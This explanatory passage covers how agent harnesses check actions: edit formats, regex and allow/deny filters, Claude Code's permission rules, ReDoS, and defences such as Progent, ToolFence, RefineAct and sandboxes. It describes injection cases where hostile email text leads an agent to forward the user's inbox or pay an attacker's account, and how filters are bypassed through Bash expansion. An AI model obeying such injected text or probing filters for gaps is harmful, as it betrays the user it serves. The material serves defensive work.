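It wants five retries, so it asks the harness to replace line 11 with `retries = 5`. In the meantime, another edit has added an import at the top of the file and moved everything down by one line. Line 11 is now `timeout = 30`, and the edit produces this:

```
11  retries = 5
12  retries = 3
13  verbose = False
```

The timeout is gone, and the number of retries is still 3 because the later line overrides the earlier one. The file is valid Python, and the harness reports that the edit succeeded. A search for `retries = 3` would have found the right line wherever it was.

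Althoubi wrote 640 edits to 224 Python files in each format, then disturbed them by shifting lines or changing the indentation. These are the results in per cent:

| Format | Correct, undisturbed | Correct, disturbed | Silent failure, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact | 100 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Search and replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 100 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Search and replace, approximate | 100 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
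| Unified diff | 100 | 37.5 to 53.6 | 0 |
| Line range | 100 | 0 | 99.1 |

The success rates aren't a fair ranking, because each format was tested only with the disturbances that apply to it. Even without any disturbance, the whole-function format changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases, because a file can contain several functions with the same name.

The 99.1% was nearly guaranteed, since an edit to line 11 will hit the wrong line if the right one has moved to line 12. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real agents, but it is easy to cause, because adding a line near the top of a file moves everything below it. Models also get line numbers wrong in files that haven't changed. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested edits that a program applied by line number alone, and the models struggled to give exact numbers even when every line in the file was numbered.

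Exact search and replace failed in more than 80% of the disturbed cases, but every failure left the file unchanged. The agent can read the file again and write a new edit.

### Near matches and double matches

An exact search is safe only if the harness also rejects ambiguous matches. If the old text is `return None` and the file contains it five times, the search doesn't identify which one the agent meant to change. When Althoubi had the harness take the first match, silent failures rose from zero to 2.0%. Rejecting ambiguous matches also blocks a noticeable share of edits. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 search-and-replace edits failed, all because the quoted text occurred in more than one place. An agent can usually fix this by quoting a few more lines.

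Approximate matching accepts text that only resembles the quotation. Its rate of silent failure rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when an edit had several parts, because each part then quoted less text. In those tests, approximate matching never rejected an edit, so every edit applied in the wrong place was a silent failure.

Coding agents use loose matching. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn, starting with an exact one. One of them looks for the first and last lines of the quoted text. If several places fit, it accepts a similarity of only 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the text in between.

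Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, is much stricter:

1. If the quoted text is too short, refuse.
2. If it matches exactly one place, either exactly or apart from spacing, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, find the two most similar places. Apply the edit to the better one only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and it leads the other by at least 0.20.
4. If not, refuse.

Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for approximate matching. Althoubi considers approximate matching reasonable if tests or a reviewer will catch a wrong edit later, and recommends against it otherwise.

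### Giving the check something to compare

The format of an action limits what any check can catch. If an agent specifies an edit only by line number, such as "replace line 11", a checker can't tell whether the line still contains what the agent expects. If the agent also quotes the old text, the checker can compare the quote with the file. The quote is redundant when the two match, but it reveals an error when they don't, much as the last digit of a credit card number lets a shop detect most typing errors.

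Developers add this kind of redundancy in several ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found exact string replacement in 5 of 13 open-source coding agents. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a format that combines a line number with at least one quoted line to delete. In early experiments, requiring the quoted line made the model's line numbers less likely to be off by one.

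*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, 2026) proposes a shorter form of quotation. When the agent reads a file, the harness labels each line with its number and a tag computed from its content, as in `2:f1`. The agent refers to this label in its edit. If the tag no longer matches the line's content, the harness rejects the edit. A two-digit hexadecimal tag has 256 possible values, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old tag by chance.

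Bölük compared these tags with exact replacement and with the patch format of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using 16 models and 180 small bug fixes in JavaScript files. The tags matched or beat exact replacement for most models. The patch format did worst for nearly all of them, and Grok 4 failed to write a usable patch 50.7% of the time. A format that is easy to check can still be a poor choice if the model can't write it. The test counted the bugs that models fixed, so it doesn't show how many edits went silently wrong.

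The harness can also check the file rather than the edit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces an edit tool that rejects edits to a file if the agent hasn't read all of it, or if something else has modified it since. This prevents many edits based on outdated text, whatever the edit format, but it doesn't help if the model miscounts the lines.

### Where patterns fit

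A regular expression would be a poor substitute for `bash -n` because shell commands can be nested to any depth. An approximate pattern would refuse some valid commands and accept some broken ones. When the receiving program has a parser that can read text without executing it, the harness should use that parser. Such parsers exist for Bash, JSON and Python.

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to check whether a command had changed on its way to a program. One compares the two texts character by character, and the other parses both and compares the results. The character comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 pairs where the meaning was the same. The parser's results matched the human judges' on all 115 pairs in the test.

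Patterns work well for small formats that the harness's author has defined. In the toy agent's grammar, the pattern itself defines which actions are valid, such as `click[12]`, so a mismatch is certainly an error and the harness can block the action. If the pattern describes what another program accepts, like the list of grep's options, a mismatch only suggests an error, and a warning is usually better.

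But the toy agent's `click[12]` has the same weakness as an edit by line number. If the page reloads with a new link at the top, link 12 may be a different link, and the action will still match the pattern. The author could require the link's text as well, as in `click[12 "Add to Cart"]`:

```
click\[[0-9]+ "[^"\n]+"\]
```

The pattern checks that the agent has supplied the link's text, and a lookup then compares it with the text of link 12 on the current page. If they differ, the harness refuses the click and reports what link 12 is now. This wouldn't help on a page where every table row has a "Delete" link, because the label is the same after the shift, so the action would also have to name the item in the row.

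## Pattern filters as a defence against hostile instructions

Althoubi's checker is meant to catch an agent's accidental mistakes. But an agent that reads web pages, emails or other people's files can also come across text written to misdirect it. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it may write a harmful action that is correctly formatted. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

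*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. One of the recent emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards it, then posts the summary as requested, so the user may never notice.

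In this threat model, the attacker can write anything into the material the agent reads, but can't change the user's request, the model or the harness. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also lets the attacker write tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

A filter's error rate on honest mistakes is a poor predictor of how well it will stop hostile instructions. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the harmful commands that agents write by accident. An attacker can look for commands in the remaining 1% and use only those. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Many systems of their time had features that prevented mistakes, but they thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

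### The text and its effect

A full match guarantees that a string belongs to a certain set, but security depends on what happens when the harness executes the string, which the match doesn't guarantee. For example, the toy agent's `click[12]` always passes the check, even if an attacker wrote the page and chose what link 12 does.

A filter tests a shell command as the model wrote it, but Bash changes the text before running it. Bash replaces variables with their values and wildcards with file names, removes quotation marks, and sometimes runs one command to produce part of another. The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters of 10 because the filters and Bash interpreted the same text differently, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

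An action can cause harm even when its text has only one reading. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a hostile message from another source names a different account. The agent calls the right tool with the right amount but the wrong recipient. A pattern that accepts any well-formed account number allows the payment, just as a schema accepts a wrong city.

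### Allowlists and denylists

With an allowlist, the harness runs only the actions that match a listed pattern. With a denylist, it runs every action except those that match. Both lists are usually incomplete, so an allowlist can block harmless actions, while a denylist can let harmful ones run.

Omissions are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. If a coding agent needs `git log` but its allowlist contains only `git status`, `git diff` and `pytest`, the harness refuses a harmless command, somebody notices, and the developer adds it to the list. If a developer writes a denylist of programs that delete files and forgets one, everything appears to work until an agent uses that program.

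Saltzer and Schroeder recommend allowlists, which base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion," because a mistake in one tends to cause a refusal that people notice quickly. Normal use may never reveal a mistake in a blocklist, since it tends to allow access.

An allowlist entry can be too broad. If a developer gets tired of adding git commands one at a time and permits `git` followed by anything, the list allows many commands the developer never considered. False positives can therefore weaken security, because they tempt people to loosen the rules.

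### How Claude Code matches commands

Claude Code, a coding agent, uses both kinds of list. The documentation from its developer, Anthropic, describes three kinds of rule:

- An allow rule lets matching commands run without asking the user.
- An ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user first.
- A deny rule blocks matching commands.

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. More specific rules get no priority, so an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect if a deny rule covers `aws *`. In manual mode, Claude Code generally prompts the user for approval before running a shell command that matches no rule, except for a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`.

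The patterns are simpler than regular expressions. An asterisk stands for any text, and everything else has to match as written. A rule must fit the whole command, so `git log *` works like a full match with this regular expression:

```
git log( .*)?
```

The pattern `git log *` accepts `git log` alone or followed by a space and any other text. The space before the asterisk keeps a pattern from matching other programs whose names start with the same letters. For example, `ls*` matches `lsof`, but `ls *` doesn't.

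Claude Code splits compound commands at separators such as `&&` and `;` before matching them against its rules. A compound command runs without asking the user only if every part is allowed. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, including a command nested inside another. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, an allow rule must match both the link and the file it points to, whereas a deny rule applies if it matches either.

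If Claude Code can parse only part of a command, it asks the user instead of assuming that the command is read-only. In manual mode, it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which are too long for its analysis.

Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule is still useful against honest mistakes. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits on file and network access that don't depend on the command's text.

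### Why a regular expression can't follow nested commands

A filter has to keep track of nesting to find commands inside other commands. A regular expression can't do this if the nesting can be arbitrarily deep.

Suppose a finite automaton with k states accepts `x` inside any number of balanced brackets, such as `[x]` or `[[x]]`, and rejects everything else. Now let it read k opening brackets:

1. Count the state it starts in and the state after each bracket. That makes k + 1 moments but only k different states, so the automaton must be in the same state at two of them.
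2. Call these moments "after i brackets" and "after j brackets", where j is larger than i.
3. The automaton remembers nothing except its state, so from here on it can't distinguish i opening brackets from j.
4. It has to accept i opening brackets, an `x` and i closing brackets. It therefore also accepts j opening brackets, an `x` and i closing brackets, which aren't balanced.

For example, an automaton with three states might be in the same state after one opening bracket as after three. In that case, if it accepts `[x]`, it also accepts `[[[x]`.

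Adding states to a finite automaton raises the nesting depth it can check but doesn't remove the limit. If a harness needs to allow at most five levels, a regular expression can describe them all and reject anything deeper. For unlimited depth, the checker needs a stack, as in a pushdown automaton. Some regular-expression libraries have recursive patterns that can match nested brackets, but these aren't regular expressions in the strict sense, so a finite automaton can't run them in one pass.

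A parser with a stack solves the nesting problem, but it still reads the command before Bash fills in the variables and file names.

### When the check itself gets stuck

An attacker can also target the filter. *Regular expression Denial of Service*, a page from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes attacks in which a crafted string makes a matching engine run for a very long time. Engines that backtrack, like Python's, are vulnerable if the pattern is badly written.

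The standard example is `(a+)+`, which means one or more groups, each made of one or more letters "a". It describes exactly the same strings as `a+`, but the engine can divide the letters into groups in many ways. Thirty letters have 29 gaps between them, and a new group may or may not start at each gap, so the number of divisions is

```
2^29 = 536,870,912
```

If the string contains only the 30 letters, a full match succeeds at the first attempt. If a different character follows them, no division of the letters can match, but a simple backtracking engine tries every division before it fails. At ten million attempts per second, this takes about 54 seconds. Adding ten more letters multiplies the time by 1,024, to about 15 hours. A finite automaton for the same pattern would need only 31 lookups for the 31-character string.

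In an agent, the string being checked could be a search query that the model copied from a hostile page. The harness would hang on the check, and the agent would stop working.

These flaws are common. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of software weaknesses, links inefficient regular expressions to 908 known vulnerabilities, including one published in September 2026. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a May 2025 warning about several patterns in vLLM, a program for running language models.

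Sourcery's *Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* recommends using patterns that run in linear time and limiting input length and computing resources. The best protection is an engine that guarantees linear time, such as Google's RE2. RE2 lacks some features of other engines, such as the ability to require a later part of the string to repeat an earlier part.

A length limit doesn't make `(a+)+` safe, since 30 letters are already too many, but it does help with patterns whose running time grows with the square of the input's length. A time limit works for any pattern, but the harness must refuse the action when time runs out. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the filter by overloading it.

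### What a refusal message gives away

Detailed error messages help an honest agent correct its action, as in Ray and Goyal's text games. If the agent is following an attacker's instructions, the same details may help it find a harmful action that passes the filter. The attacker may also learn these details, such as by running the same software and observing what it refuses.

Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request. Repeating the request is sensible because it puts the user's task back at the end of the conversation. Suggesting other tools or arguments is riskier, since the agent may still be pursuing the attacker's goal.

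A rejection message that quotes the rule helps an attacker more when the rule comes from a denylist than when it comes from an allowlist, because a denylist entry identifies the text to avoid. Suppose instead that the user asked the agent to write to Alice, and the harness allows no other recipient. Knowing this rule doesn't help an attacker who wants the inbox sent elsewhere.

Keeping the rules secret is a poor solution. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design, and the rules of an open-source agent are public anyway. The harness can still keep private data, such as a list of approved bank accounts, out of its messages. It can also log the full details for the developer and stop the run after a few refusals, so the agent can't go on testing the filter.

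### Smaller tools, without a shell

Instead of trying to filter a whole shell language, a developer can give the agent less to write. If the agent needs to run tests, the harness can offer a tool called `run_tests` with one argument, a file name that must fully match this pattern:

```
tests/[a-z_]+\.py
```

The pattern leaves no room for spaces, quotation marks or a second command, and it can't name a path outside the `tests` folder. The harness then starts the test program directly and passes the file name as a separate argument. In Python:

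```
subprocess.run(["pytest", file])
```

No shell interprets the file name, so nothing expands or splits it after the check.

The pattern controls which program starts and which file it receives, but not what the tests do, because a test file is a program and the agent may have written it. Limiting the damage a test can do requires restricting what the running program can access.

### Permissions for one task

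Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. An agent's job changes with every request. It needs permission to send email if the user asks it to send Alice an update, but not if the user asks for a summary of unread messages.

In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything the attacker could have changed. A rule names a tool and can set conditions, such as regular expressions, on its arguments. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent implements its rules in JSON Schema, so a regular expression in a rule presumably needs anchors to require a full match.

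The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. If so, they need approval; otherwise, they take effect immediately. In the example with Alice's to-do list, adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack requires approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent can limit posts to that recipient automatically. If the hostile email leads the model to propose a rule for sending email, that rule also needs approval.

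Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with hostile text in the data. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The tests automatically approved every request for more permissions, as a careless user might, so the improvement didn't depend on anyone spotting the attacks. The initial rules alone lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

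Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. If a user asks an agent to buy a laptop, a hostile product page may still lead it to choose the laptop the attacker wants.

ToolFence also checks where each sensitive value came from. The recipient of a payment must be the exact one in the user's request, or come from a specified field of a specified source, such as the bill the user named. An account number from any other email fails, even if it is correctly formatted. The permission also limits the number of payments, so if the user asked for one, the agent can't make it twice.

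Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, these percentages of attacks succeeded:

| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text returned by tools | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2 | 4.2 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1 | 6.1 |
| AgentLAB | Long chains of ordinary-looking steps | 76.3 | 29.4 |

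ToolFence had a modest effect on task completion and speed. Without any attack, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it, and runs with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long in the subset that Li and colleagues timed. But the 29.4% on AgentLAB is a reason not to trust a perfect score on one benchmark, especially since a real attacker can study the defence and adapt.

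### RefineAct: a specification from the user's request

Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, go further and derive a plan that also fixes the order of the steps. Their system has three stages:

1. A language model translates the user's request into a goal with parameters and conditions, written in Prolog, a logic programming language.
2. A second model turns the goal into a series of tool calls. Each call has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which becomes true afterwards. The model also lists risky pieces of text for particular tools.
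3. As the agent works, a Prolog program checks each proposed action against the plan and the list.

Suppose the user writes "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The plan is to check the balance and then make the transfer. If the agent tries to make the transfer first, RefineAct blocks it and replies that the balance isn't known yet. After the balance check, the transfer still needs confirmation before it can go ahead.

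The example also shows a weakness, which is that the checker can enforce only what the plan contains. The user required the balance to exceed $1,000, but the plan printed in the paper requires only that the balance be known.

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The average time per task rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds. Dividing the extra time by the reduction in the share of tasks with a violation gives about 53 extra seconds for each such task avoided.

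RefineAct approved 50.7% of the 1,081 proposed actions outright, sent 27.0% back for revision, required user consent for 21.4%, and rejected 0.9%. After a request for revision, the agent produced an acceptable action within three attempts in 68% of cases. The rate was 95% for software-development tasks but only 51% for smart-home and robot tasks.

Some of the improvement may not come from the checks. A stronger model, o1, wrote the plans, and the agent without RefineAct had no plan to follow. In the consent step, RefineAct itself inserts an approval statement, and the paper doesn't describe real users deciding whether to approve.

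Batole and colleagues didn't test RefineAct against injected instructions. Its basic idea suits that threat, because the specification comes from a request that the attacker can't change. Its list of risky text is less suitable, because it is a denylist that uses partial matching. Its retry rule is also less suitable, because if three retries fail, the agent goes ahead with its last proposed action, unless that action was to declare the task finished. That may be a reasonable compromise for honest mistakes, since the plan could be wrong, but a security check should refuse the action.

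### Limits outside the text

A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs, however the command is written. Claude Code's sandbox limits the files and network addresses that shell commands and any programs they start can access. The University of Vermont explains in a user guide (August 2026) that the operating system's kernel enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what the command does.

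A sandbox also has gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, so it doesn't restrict an email that the agent sends through a separate tool. If a task requires access to a website, the sandbox has to allow that connection, which the agent could also use to upload private data.

The harness can prompt the user to approve actions like these, but people stop paying attention if the prompts come too often. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. RefineAct required consent 231 times in 144 tasks, or about 1.6 times per task. Progent prompts less often because only new permissions need approval, and these made up 6% of its rule updates in the AgentDojo tests.

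The wording of the confirmation question matters too. A user can't easily judge a long shell command, but most people would stop if asked, "Send your whole inbox to an address you have never written to?"
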